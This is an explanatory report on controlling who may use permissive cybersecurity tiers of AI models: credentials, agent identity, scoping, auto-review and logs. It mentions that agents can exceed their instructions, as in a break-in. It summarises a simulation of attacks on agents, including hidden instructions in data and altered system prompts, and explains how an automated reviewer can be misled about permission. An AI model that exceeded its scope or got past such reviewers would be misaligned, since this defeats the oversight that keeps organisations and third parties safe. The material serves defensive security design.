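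The calculation assumes that the thief copies the credential once and then loses access to the machine. An intruder who stays on the bank's server can copy each new token as it arrives, so short token lifetimes make little difference until somebody removes the intruder. Even one token may be enough for an automated attack, which could send many requests in half an hour.

### Anthropic's rules by tier

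Anthropic currently asks organisations with Defense Access to use any form of multi-factor login, and lets their programs use API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting API keys for this tier. It recommends moving to workload identity federation now. Customers who joined the programme before October's changes keep their old security requirements for the access they already had.

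The rules for Red Team Access and Specialized Access are harder to interpret. Applicants for both tiers must declare that they replace API keys at least every seven days. But Anthropic's set-up instructions require administrators to turn off API keys in any workspace that uses either tier, which would leave no usable keys there to replace.

The declaration may cover an organisation's other API keys, including those in workspaces without restricted access, but Anthropic's application page doesn't explain this. For the restricted workspaces, "off" seems to be the rule that applies, because the console enforces it. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* supports this, as it tells people whose requests fail to check their single sign-on session or federated token and doesn't suggest checking for an expired API key.

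| Organisation's access | How people sign in | How programs connect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Company single sign-on | API key tied to an approved project |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Company single sign-on | API key tied to an approved project, by default only from listed addresses |
| Anthropic Defense Access, before 15 December 2026 | Any multi-factor login | API key lasting up to seven days, or a short-lived token |
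| Anthropic Defense Access, from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant login | Short-lived token |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant login | Short-lived token, with API keys off |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant login and single sign-on | Short-lived token, with API keys off |

OpenAI's allowlist prevents a stolen GPT-6 Cyber API key from working outside approved networks, while Anthropic's API tokens expire. A bank could use both methods with Anthropic, which also offers an optional allowlist. Together, they would stop a thief who uses a fresh token from outside the bank's network and one who finds an expired token inside it.

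### Agents that act for staff

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of steps. Suppose the bank's tester starts an agent to look for flaws in the payments server, and it sends hundreds of requests overnight. If one of them goes to a supplier's server, the bank needs to know which agent sent it and who started that agent.

Many credentials identify only the person or only the program. Anthropic treats every request made with a personal API key as coming from the employee who owns the key. If the agent uses the tester's personal key, its requests appear in the log under her name and can't be distinguished from ones she typed herself. With a service account, the log identifies the program but not necessarily the person who started it. An older kind of key belongs to a workspace and isn't tied to a particular person or program. It keeps working after the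 employee who created it leaves the bank.

A delegated token can identify both the person whose authority is in use and the program using it. A standard extension to OAuth, a widely used system for letting one program act on a user's behalf, has a field for each. A log entry could then record that agent 7 sent the request for employee 4127, under permission that covered the payments server until midnight. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues to extend OAuth so that a user can give an agent limited authority and later revoke it.

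Anthropic's federated tokens act as a service account, so an organisation that wants to identify both the agent and the person who started it has to record some of this itself. The bank could give each agent its own service account and have its scheduling system record who starts each run. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* presents separate identities and audit trails as an advantage over a shared API key, but that advantage is lost if twelve testers run their agents under one service account. If the bank starts its agents through GitHub Actions, GitHub's identity token includes the name of the user who started the job, which the bank can match with the time and service account in Anthropic's records.

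Some companies sell identity systems for agents. One of them, WSO2, documents a set-up in which an agent signs in to WSO2's server with its own ID and secret, receives a signed token, and exchanges it for a short-lived token that gives access to Claude. Each agent then has a separate name in the records. But the secret needs the same care as an API key. If it never changes, the Claude token's short lifetime gives much less protection.

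Agents also need credentials for the systems they work on. Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* explains how Claude can call Google Cloud with a short-lived identity token instead of a stored key. If the bank gives the agent its own identity there, the team defending the cloud system can see which agent is calling and withdraw its access without locking out the tester.

With both names in the log, an investigator at the bank can tell that the tester started the agent, but not whether she asked for everything it did. Agents can exceed their instructions, as in July's break-in at Hugging Face, so the investigator would also need the instructions she gave it.

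### A simulated test of agent identity

Nguyen and Husain tested their own system for checking agents' identities in a simulation published in November 2026. The simulation had eight imaginary organisations, each with five agents that did university office work such as admissions and financial aid. Most of the attacks took place within a single organisation, and the rest involved two.

Their system has four sets of checks that can block a request. The identity check requires each agent to sign its requests with a private key. A trust check confirms that a recognised organisation issued the agent's certificate, a signed document linking the key to its owner. Before the receiving agent starts work, an attestation check compares its model, its tools and a fingerprint of its system prompt (its standing instructions) with the approved versions. Policy rules apply to each attempt to read or change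 a database. The system also keeps a signed log.

Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks on agents running five models, adding four sets of checks one at a time. At each stage, they ran most attacks 75 times, with five wordings and three attempts per wording on each model. The agents stopped 43% of attacks with no checks, usually because the model itself refused, and 84% with all four sets.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all four sets |
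|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials asks for a student's record | 20% | 100% |
| Impersonator uses a certificate that no recognised authority signed | 53% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model for another | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation orders a change to another's records without authority | 15% | 71% |
| Data contains hidden instructions for the agent | 51% | 52% |
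| Authorised agents combine private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

The checks had almost no effect on ordinary work. Agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without them and 92% with them, and the checks for a typical request took about 174 millionths of a second.

The swapped model shows why an agent's identity needs to cover more than its private key. The replacement model did the job normally and the agent's key and certificate were still valid, so only the attestation check detected the swap. An access holder could have the same problem if somebody changed an approved testing agent's instructions without changing its credentials.

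The results are less encouraging for genuine credentials that have been stolen. Nguyen and Husain call one of their attacks "stolen certificate", but the impersonator in it has a certificate that the system can't verify. An attacker who stole a real agent's private key could produce valid signatures. They acknowledge that their system wouldn't detect this theft, so somebody would have to notice it and cancel the certificate.

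The checks also didn't help much against insiders. In one attack, a staff member asked the financial aid office to export every award record for use elsewhere. The agents stopped this in 96% of trials without the checks and 81% with them. Nguyen and Husain attribute swings of 10 to 25 points in such cases to chance, because none of the checks would explain them. Requests to combine the two offices' data were hard to judge for a different reason, which was that a legitimate task could require the same combination. Their system let those requests through and marked them in the log for someone to review.

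The overall figure of 84% also needs some caution. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran trials only with no checks and with the set of checks meant to stop the attack, and inferred the other results. On the 11 attacks that they ran at every stage, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. A panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had succeeded, and four of them were also among the models tested. The five tested models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were all small or old by late 2026. Newer models might refuse more of the attacks without any checks, or carry out the rest more skilfully.

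The simulation also ran inside a single program on one computer, so no signature or certificate crossed a network. In a real deployment, each agent's host computer would report which model and prompt the agent was running. An attacker who controlled that computer could report the approved versions while running something else. Nguyen and Husain suggest that security hardware could make such reports harder to fake, but they haven't built this.

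## Limiting authorised use to named projects, people and targets

A verified login shows the provider who or what is connecting, but not whether the bank has approved the work. The bank can make approved work easier to recognise by limiting it to one project, a short list of people and a written list of targets. A request for exploit code from the marketing department's project then looks odd, even if a security tester might word it the same way.

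### What counts as internal use

OpenAI defines internal use as work by the organisation's "own authorized team". This excludes customer traffic, security services for outsiders and product features that pass other people's requests to a model with Daybreak access. OpenAI separately limits targets to systems that the access holder owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The bank's team could test a supplier's server for the bank's own purposes if the supplier had explicitly agreed.

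Anthropic defines internal use as security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. In October, it described the programme's coverage in roughly those words, although bug bounty hunters could already apply. It now also counts bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (reporting a flaw privately so that the owner can fix it) as internal use. Researchers must work independently, follow the bounty programme's rules and not be acting for a client. Every tier covers this work.

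A request that names another company's website is therefore weaker evidence of misuse than it might seem. An independent researcher with Defense Access could test other companies' systems every day without breaking the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits testing with the system owner's authorisation or within the scope of an authorised bounty programme or disclosure policy, as long as the work is legal. Many bounty programmes publish their permitted targets, so a reviewer could look some of them up, but private permission from a supplier is much harder to check.

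### From approval to a single request

OpenAI confirms which models, users and parts of the account it has approved, but leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it, so approval alone doesn't reduce refusals.

For programs that use the API, the administrator enables Daybreak on a project, a division of the account with its own keys and settings. Only an owner of the whole API organisation can do this, so owning the project isn't enough. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak on the default project. The bank's red team, the staff who imitate attackers, therefore needs a central administrator to switch on Daybreak in a project of its own.

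In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* told companies with customer traffic to keep security work in a separate organisation or workspace. Project controls now let one API organisation hold both kinds of work, which is more convenient but makes it more important to use the right project.

Staff who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through ChatGPT need a different setting. The owner of the company's shared ChatGPT account, called a workspace, keeps Daybreak off by default and turns it on for a particular role, such as "red team". The API setting doesn't affect this one, and an administrator of one OpenAI product doesn't automatically get the same powers in another.

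An approved tester still has to turn on the Daybreak toggle in Codex before making a request. If she leaves it off, she gets the standard safeguards, which are enough for most ordinary programming.

A program makes the same choice through the `access_programs.cyber` field in its request. The value `standard` keeps the normal refusals, `daybreak_blue` requests reduced refusals on models that support Blue, and `daybreak_red` gives access to the cyber models. The field doesn't select the model, so a request for GPT-6 Cyber must also name it. On earlier models, a request without the field could get the highest Daybreak tier available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard refusals if the field is missing. On these newer models, a Daybreak value therefore shows that somebody chose reduced refusals, though a programmer may have set it months ago in a script that runs every night.

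| Setting | Who controls it | What it proves about a request | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation approval | OpenAI | It came through a vetted organisation's account | Which employee sent it, and why |
| Daybreak enabled on a project | Owner of the API organisation | An administrator chose this project, and the sender had one of its keys | Whether the sender should have had the key |
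| Daybreak enabled for a role | Workspace owner | The account belongs to a group the company selected | Whether the group's membership is up to date |
| Toggle in Codex | User | Someone using the account turned on reduced refusals | What they wanted to do with them |
| `access_programs.cyber` | Whoever wrote or runs the program | The program asked for a particular tier | Whether anyone considered this particular request |

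Anthropic's controls are similar. In Claude Console, its site for API customers, an administrator assigns the grant to a workspace other than the default one. A workspace is a division of the account, much like a project at OpenAI. In Claude Enterprise, the administrator assigns the grant to a custom role. Companies on the smaller Team plan can't divide access, so everyone with an account gets the same reduced refusals, including staff who don't do security work.

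What an Anthropic workspace name proves depends slightly on the credential. According to Anthropic, some API keys work in only one workspace, while others let the sender name the workspace in each request, provided the user or service account behind the key has access to it. With the second kind of key, an employee who belongs to both the security team's workspace and another could still send unapproved work under the security team's name.

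### Seat limits

Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Defense Access has no default limit. Each of the organisation's administrators takes up a seat because Anthropic automatically adds them to every workspace. A bank with ten administrators therefore has 65 seats left for its red team, or 15 for the group that tests critical systems.

If an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic suspends the programme in every workspace until the number comes back down, so adding one person too many could lock out all the others. This gives administrators a good reason to remove people who have left the team, but a careless administrator could halt a test halfway through. If the suspension also covers workspaces with Defense Access, as Anthropic's wording suggests, the bank's defenders could lose access during a real attack.

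Limiting the number of users doesn't ensure that they are the right people. Under Anthropic's rules, an organisation may give access to the two higher tiers only to members of the team named in its application. If a bank reported 30 testers in its application and has 10 administrators, Anthropic would expect it to use about 40 seats, and 70 would be worth asking about.

### Putting the scope in writing

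The right project and role show that the tester may use the model, but she also needs permission from someone with authority over a particular system to attack it, and that person may not be her manager. At the bank, the head of the payments department might control the payments server, while the head of security controls only the team that tests it.

The permission is most useful when it is written in enough detail for someone else to compare it with what happened. For example, it might allow two named testers to attack the payments test server from 10 p.m. on Friday until 4 a.m. on Saturday. They could run exploits and read a harmless file to prove they got in, but they couldn't change records or use customers' accounts. A request on Tuesday afternoon, or one naming another server, would fall outside the permission even if it came from the right project.

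Start and end times also prevent an old permission from covering new work. Without them, a tester could rely on consent a supplier gave last year, even if the supplier expected only one weekend of tests.

OpenAI advises organisations to limit their first Daybreak job to something narrow, such as one code repository or one security alert. It also tells them to name in advance who will run the work and who will review it.

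### Permission profiles and automatic review

An AI agent may go outside its scope even when its instructions state the limits. The bank can enforce part of the scope with a permission profile, a set of rules for what Codex may do on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that a profile lists the files that commands may read or change and the network destinations they may reach. For Friday's test, the bank could let Codex reach only the payments test server. Codex blocks private network addresses by default, so a test of an internal server needs an explicit exception.

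Broad rules can undo much of this protection. If the bank allows every address ending in its own domain name, the agent could also reach a recruitment site that a supplier runs for the bank under that domain. A rule permitting a destination doesn't establish that the destination is safe or that its owner has agreed to a test. The rules apply only to commands that Codex runs locally inside its sandbox, a restricted environment, while browser tools and connected apps have separate controls.

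A user's own settings can add folders to a company-created profile, so the profile on a tester's laptop doesn't reliably show what her agent could do. OpenAI lets administrators restrict staff to a list of approved profiles and impose other limits centrally. These restrictions are better evidence of what the agent could do, provided the tester can't change them.

If the agent needs to do something outside its sandbox, it has to ask. A person can answer, or the bank can use auto-review, in which a second agent decides. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process:

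1. The working agent asks for approval, for instance to contact an address that the network rules block.
2. The reviewing agent receives a condensed record of the conversation and the exact action proposed.
3. It approves or denies the action and gives a reason.
4. After a denial, the working agent must find a safer way or ask the user. Codex interrupts it after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

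The reviewer checks for actions such as searching for passwords, sending secrets to untrusted destinations and causing irreversible damage. A company can add its own policy, so the bank could tell the reviewer to deny actions against any target not listed in the written permission. A user can ask to retry a denied action once, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

In August, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers who gave Codex full access to switch to auto-review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar internal arrangement that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

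Auto-review can't correct a mistake in the original boundaries, because it examines only requests to cross them. If someone accidentally puts the supplier's server on the allowed list, the agent can attack it without review. The reviewer may also be easy to mislead about permission. If the tester writes that the supplier has agreed, the conversation might contain nothing to contradict her.

Neither control prevents deliberate misuse by a person. The tester could ask for an exploit, copy it to another computer and run it against the supplier by hand.

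### One person who can cut access

In an opinion article for TechRadar, a principal engineer who contributes to AI security standards argues that a provider's approval process only determines who can use the model, and that the organisation must still decide what the model may connect to. The engineer recommends keeping that decision outside the model, in fixed rules that software enforces. A permission profile fits this recommendation better than auto-review, in which another model makes the judgement.

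The article also recommends naming one person who can pause or end access without calling a committee. An agent can send hundreds of requests in the time it takes several departments to arrange a meeting. This person would also be responsible for the scope of access and for monitoring its use, and the organisation would practise a shutdown before giving the model access to sensitive data.

A single owner may be asleep, on holiday or involved in the misuse. A deputy with the same authority would solve most of this, and the bank could still require two people to restore access. Cutting off access by mistake usually delays testing by a few hours, whereas leaving an intruder connected could do much more harm. It is less clear which is worse when defenders are using the model to respond to an attack, so the owner should be able to suspend the red team's access without affecting the defenders'.

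The owner also needs the technical means to act. With OpenAI's products, one administrator may control the API projects and another the ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI warns that project changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply. In an emergency, the bank should therefore also stop the agent, disable its credentials and block its network connection.

### A bank with three groups

Suppose the bank uses Claude Console and follows Anthropic's advice to keep each grant in its own workspace. Forty developers who fix security flaws have Defense Access in one workspace, and the defenders who investigate attacks have Defense Access in another. The red team's 30 testers have Red Team Access in a third. No one else has a grant.

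The bank's developers and defenders have separate workspaces even though they have the same tier. A request to analyse malware therefore looks routine from the defenders and slightly unusual from the developers.

Now suppose somebody outside the red team wants to break into the payments login page. The result depends on how they try:

| Attempt | Likely result | What the bank should make of it |
|---|---|---|
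| A developer asks for the exploit in the developers' workspace | Claude may refuse or a classifier may block the request | Perhaps an attempt to confirm a flaw before fixing it, which Defense Access can cover |
| A developer's program tries to use the red team's workspace | A 401 error, meaning that Anthropic didn't accept the credential | Often a set-up mistake or an expired token; repeated attempts need an explanation |
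| An employee without a grant requests a restricted model from the default workspace | A 404 error, meaning that the model isn't available there | Probably a wrong setting or curiosity |
| A developer borrows a tester's open session | Claude may help | The workspace and name both look right, so the bank needs other evidence |
| A former tester, now a developer, still belongs to the red team's workspace | Claude may help | Her name and workspace match, but the current staff list doesn't |

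At OpenAI, a request from a project without the right tier could end in a refusal or an error called `cyber_policy`. Approved users can get the same results when a safeguard blocks them, so a refusal doesn't prove an attempted break-in, and OpenAI warns against treating it as proof that access is missing.

Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* describes Claude Enterprise permissions as additive, so someone in two groups can have the powers of both. A former tester added to the developers' group would therefore keep her red-team access until someone removed her from the red-team group.

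Some invented figures show how much a workspace can reveal. Suppose 2% of authorised requests for exploits come from the wrong workspace because of mistakes, compared with 40% of misuse. Suppose also that the odds of misuse were 1 to 1,000 before anybody checked the workspace. Using the same form of Bayes' rule as before:

wrong workspace: 1/1,000 × (40% ÷ 2%) = 1/50

right workspace: 1/1,000 × (60% ÷ 98%) ≈ 1/1,630

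A request from the wrong workspace is 20 times as likely to be misuse as it was before the workspace was known, although an innocent mistake is still much more likely. A request from the right workspace is only slightly less likely to be misuse than before, because under these assumptions most misuse comes from there too.

### A correct label and an unauthorised target

The supplier's server remains the hardest case. On Tuesday, the tester uses her own login, the red team's project and the correct request field. The provider can see that these are in order and can see the server's address, but it usually can't tell who owns the server or whether the owner has agreed to the test. Naming the project "authorised red team" doesn't prove the test is authorised, since an administrator can choose any name.

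Looking up the address may not help, because public registers often name the hosting company rather than the customer renting the server. Private addresses are even less informative, because thousands of companies use the same ones inside their networks. If the tester pastes in source code instead, there may be no address to look up.

A provider could require proof that a user controls a website before helping to attack it. The owner might have to publish a code chosen by the provider in the domain's public records, as some web services already require. Anthropic similarly asks customers who link a cloud account to run a command that shows they administer it, but that check covers the account through which they use Claude, not the systems they plan to test.

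Proof of control would work reasonably well for the bank's public website. It would be awkward for private networks and for systems owned by someone else, who would have to take part. It would also miss a tester who first asks for a general exploit and chooses the target later.

The bank can compare the server's address with its written permission, but the person at the bank who signed the permission may not have had authority over the server. If the server belongs to a supplier, the bank would need to confirm the permission with the supplier.

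## Access through contractors, partners and cloud platforms

The bank might hire a testing firm instead of using its own red team. The firm's staff would then attack the bank's server through the firm's vetted account. Nearly all of a testing firm's targets normally belong to other companies, so an unfamiliar target gives the provider little reason for suspicion.

Anthropic expects outside testers to apply in their own firm's name, so the bank shouldn't add them to its workspace. Their firm needs approval for internal use and then separate approval for external use, meaning security work for customers or in a product that customers use. Anthropic reviews each service or product individually and aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval can lose its place in the programme.

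The table shows how responsibility divides when another company stands between the provider and the user.

| Arrangement | Who verifies the user | Who holds the records | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service: only the firm's staff operate the model | The provider vets the firm, and the firm checks its staff | The provider has the prompts and answers; the firm knows which employee did the work and for which customer | The provider can cut off the firm; the firm can remove an employee |
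| Constrained product: customers can't direct the model or see its raw output | The provider vets the maker, and the maker checks its customers | The provider has the product's requests; the maker knows which customer caused each one | The provider can cut off the product; the maker can remove a customer |
| Open product: customers can, for example, write their own prompts | The maker, unless the provider also vets each customer | As for a constrained product, but the requests include customers' own prompts | As for a constrained product |
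| Cloud platform: an organisation reaches the model through its cloud account | The provider vets the organisation, which decides which staff may use the account | Depends on the platform and on what the customer shares with the provider | The provider can withdraw approval; the organisation can remove an employee |

### Managed services

Under Anthropic's rules, a firm providing a managed service may give customers only finished work that its staff have reviewed, such as a report or repaired code. The firm must explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and name a security contact and the company officer who signs off.

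OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* similarly describes managed services in which trained partner staff operate the models and customers "receive the outcome". OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners including Accenture, IBM and the testing firm NCC Group. Partners can get Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the work, but can't transfer their access to customers. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight. This wording doesn't commit a partner to all of them on every job.

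A managed service limits how many people can prompt the model, but the provider has to rely on the firm running it to check its customers. A criminal could pose as the owner of someone else's website and order a test of it, and the provider would see a vetted firm doing its usual work. Anthropic defines a managed service as work on systems that the customer owns or operates, so the firm needs to confirm this before it starts.

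Staff review doesn't remove the risk either. A test report may include a working exploit, which a dishonest customer could reuse.

### Constrained and open products

A scanner that takes in a customer's code and returns a list of flaws could qualify as a constrained product. The customer can start a scan or change its settings but can't give the model instructions. In early October Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for any products. It now accepts them for constrained products, but only with Defense Access and with data retention turned on. Open products, which Anthropic calls unconstrained, are still not available.

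OpenAI's partners can build its models into "bounded product workflows", which seem much like Anthropic's constrained category. Sophos, for example, uses the models to check whether an attacker could follow a suspected route into a system, and its analysts review the proposed repairs. Cisco is testing both Blue and Red in scanners that look for hidden threats in add-ons for AI agents. OpenAI is therefore letting at least one partner test its more permissive tier in a product, while Anthropic limits products to its lowest tier.

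Customers who can't write a prompt can still choose what to scan. One could upload a rival's stolen source code and get back a list of its weaknesses. Another could hide instructions in a code comment, which the model would read with the rest of the code. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, checks on agents' identities and permissions made almost no difference to attacks that used hidden instructions.

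If the model provider notices an abusive request from a product built on its model, it may know only which product sent it. The product's maker could attach a customer number to every request, which would let the provider trace repeated abuse to one customer. Otherwise the provider must ask the maker to identify the customer or cut off everyone who uses the product.

An open product adds to the problem because customers' own prompts reach the model through the maker's account, so the maker is in effect passing on its access. This would be easier to defend if the provider vetted each customer itself, as Anthropic does on some coding tools and other outside platforms that run on Claude. A user gets an enrolment link from the platform, signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and applies for a tier there, so Anthropic knows who applied. Anthropic offers Defense Access and Red Team Access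 this way, but not Specialized Access.

### Cloud accounts and the limit on Bedrock

Many companies use Claude through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To get restricted access, they still have to apply to Anthropic and link the cloud account by running a command or creating a special role in it. This stops an applicant from claiming somebody else's account just by typing in its number.

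Linking identifies the organisation's account but not the employee using it. In early October, Anthropic told customers of Claude Platform on AWS, one of two ways to use Claude through Amazon, that their approved access would apply to every workspace. The bank could keep unrelated teams from getting access by linking a cloud account that only its red team uses.

The provider's ability to review use depends on the platform. On Google Cloud Agent Platform, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Anthropic's programme requires by default that people can review automated safety flags, but Anthropic says Bedrock, the other Amazon route, doesn't yet support this. A human reviewer can look at the work surrounding a flagged request before deciding.

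For now, only organisations exempt from Anthropic's data retention rules can use the programme on Bedrock. Anthropic already lets these organisations use the programme for internal work without keeping their prompts, so the lack of review on Bedrock presumably removes less oversight in their case than it would for other customers.

Anthropic plans to open Bedrock to more organisations through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, says this system combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Until it is generally available, Amazon customers without an exemption can apply for any tier through Claude Platform on AWS.

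### The Mythos Preview incident

Providers also hire outside companies, for example to evaluate models, and those companies' staff need access too. In April 2026 a group of outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its plan for a limited release, and had used it regularly since then. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

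The person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, says Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons. The person said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause harm. To avoid detection, its members had sent no cybersecurity prompts and had instead tried tasks such as building simple websites. The person also said they had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

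On 22 April, Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had so far found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Techopedia cited unnamed people who said the activity took place on an external development platform, not on Anthropic's production API. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so the group's size, how long it had access and what it did with the model remain unconfirmed.

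Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the group had reportedly been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg published. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group still had access, according to Bloomberg. It isn't clear when the access ended.

The access became public because somebody talked to a journalist. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests it learned of the access from Bloomberg, although it didn't say when it first knew. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, an IANS faculty member, as saying that poor anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible" if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied. Williams took the lapse as a sign that Anthropic had limited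 the release more because it was short of computing capacity than for security reasons. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a company can believe its model is dangerous and still supervise a vendor badly.

The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they reveal little about what the group did during the rest of the two weeks. The claim that nobody sent cybersecurity prompts comes from a person with an obvious interest in making the group look harmless, and only the prompt records could settle it. Anthropic's assurance about its own systems doesn't address the main worry, because the group didn't need to break into those systems to use the model.

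### How many people had access

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each of n people has the same small chance p of sharing access, and they act independently:

chance that at least one person shares access = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. With 75, the limit for one organisation with Anthropic's Red Team Access, it is about 7%. These figures are illustrative, and the limit applies to each organisation separately, so the overall risk grows as Anthropic approves more organisations. The reported route also went through a vendor that helped Anthropic evaluate its models, so counting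 only customers' staff would miss part of the risk.

Lindner went further and said that if a random forum had got in, China already had too, but the April incident doesn't show that. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* later reported that the White House had restricted exports of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline. Those suspicions were about Mythos 5, so they don't show who used Mythos Preview.

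### Which controls could have exposed the group

If the reports are right, the group looked like an authorised evaluator because it was using an authorised evaluator's access. Its harmless prompts also made it look like one, since an evaluator might well ask a model to build a website. The Next Web describes the incident as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of its vendor.

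The public accounts don't explain how the vendor's accounts worked, so the following judgements depend on some assumptions:

| Control | Would it have exposed or stopped the group? |
|---|---|
| Vetting the vendor and its workers | Probably not, because the worker had real permission to evaluate models |
| Security keys | They could have stopped friends who had only a password, but not friends using a session that the worker had opened |
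| Short-lived tokens | Not while the worker could keep getting new ones |
| Address allowlist | It could have stopped people connecting from home, but not people working through the vendor's own systems |
| Screening prompts for attacks | No, if the group really did avoid cybersecurity prompts |
| A list of accounts allowed to use each model | Yes, unless the vendor's account was supposed to have Mythos Preview |
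| Comparing sessions with assigned work | Probably, if the vendor recorded who was supposed to test which model and when |

A separate list of approved accounts for each model looks like the best of these controls, because it doesn't depend on what users type. Permission to evaluate some of a provider's models shouldn't automatically include a new one. On 7 April, only about fifty outside organisations in Project Glasswing, and any vendors Anthropic had assigned to work on Mythos Preview, were supposed to have access to the model. Anthropic could have blocked every other account, or at least checked daily for use by unlisted accounts.

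If Anthropic had hired the vendor to evaluate Mythos Preview, the account would have been on the list and the check would have found nothing wrong. Somebody would then have had to compare the sessions with the vendor's work schedule. For instance, an evaluator assigned to test the model's writing on weekday mornings shouldn't have been building websites with it on a Saturday night. Anthropic would have had the session times and the vendor would have had the schedule, so one of them would have had to send its records to the other.

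The comparison also needs a separate account for each worker. If twenty evaluators share one login, somebody on the team will often have a reason to be using the model, so an extra user is easy to miss. Anthropic also can't shut out the person who let in the outsiders without shutting out the other nineteen.

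## What the logs record and who may keep them

Ordinary tests leave records in several places, as the Mythos Preview incident did. If the bank's red team sends an agent to attack the payments test server, Anthropic logs the requests to the model, the bank's computers log the commands, and the server logs the connections. Somebody has to match these records to find out whether the attack was authorised.

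### Four sets of records

No single log contains everything an investigator needs to reconstruct a session: the person, the agent, the project, the grant, the model request, the time, the target and the written permission.

| Records | Fields to keep | Who holds them | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins and administration | Person, network address and time; who gave which project a grant, and when | The provider and the bank's own login system | What anyone asked the model |
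| Model requests and answers | Request ID, time, person or service account, agent, project, grant, prompt and answer | The provider, usually for a limited time; the bank, if it saves copies | Whether anyone ran the code that the model wrote |
| Agent tool calls and commands | Agent, person who started it, request ID, exact command, time, target and number of the written permission | The bank | Commands that somebody typed on another computer |
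| Network and target system | Source and destination addresses, time, and what the target did in response | Whoever runs the network or server | Which person or model was behind the connection |

A tool call is a model's instruction to the agent program, for example to run a command or fetch a web page, which the model can't do itself. A sandbox might block the command, or the tester might edit it first, so the bank should record both what the model proposed and what ran.

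The bank could number its written permissions and make testers enter the number when they start an agent.

### What Anthropic exports

Anthropic's customers can download a list of events, the Activity Feed, through the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, each event has a time, a type and an "actor". The actor record includes a user ID, an email address and a network address for someone who has signed in, or the key's ID for a program using an API key. Events appear within about a minute, and Anthropic keeps them for six years.

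Recording starts only when the customer first turns on the Compliance API, and Anthropic doesn't fill in most earlier events, so the bank should turn the API on before assigning its first grant.

The feed has more than 600 event types. Anthropic's list includes applying to a verification programme, adding or removing a grant for a workspace or role, and changing a declaration about a security control. It also includes each attempt by a program to exchange an identity token for access to Claude. But the list doesn't appear to include an event for each use of a grant. So the bank could learn from the feed that the red team's workspace received a grant on Monday, but not that an agent used it at 11:14 p.m. on Friday.

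The bank could work this out by checking which workspace sent the request and which grant that workspace had at the time. It would need its own record of the request, because the feed doesn't contain prompts or answers.

Anthropic also exports prompts and answers for some products but not others. Claude Enterprise customers can retrieve chats, files and transcripts of Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*. A company with just a Claude Console account gets only the Activity Feed, so if the bank's red team uses Console, its own programs have to save each prompt and answer. Claude Code can also send details of each event to a log server that the bank runs, including the prompts and answers if the bank wants them.

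Anthropic's own background processes can appear in the feed under a user's name, so an entry with the tester's user ID doesn't always mean she did something. A "viewed" event means an app loaded a chat or file, perhaps in the background, not that anyone read it. If a retention policy deletes a chat, the feed doesn't record the deletion.

### What OpenAI exports

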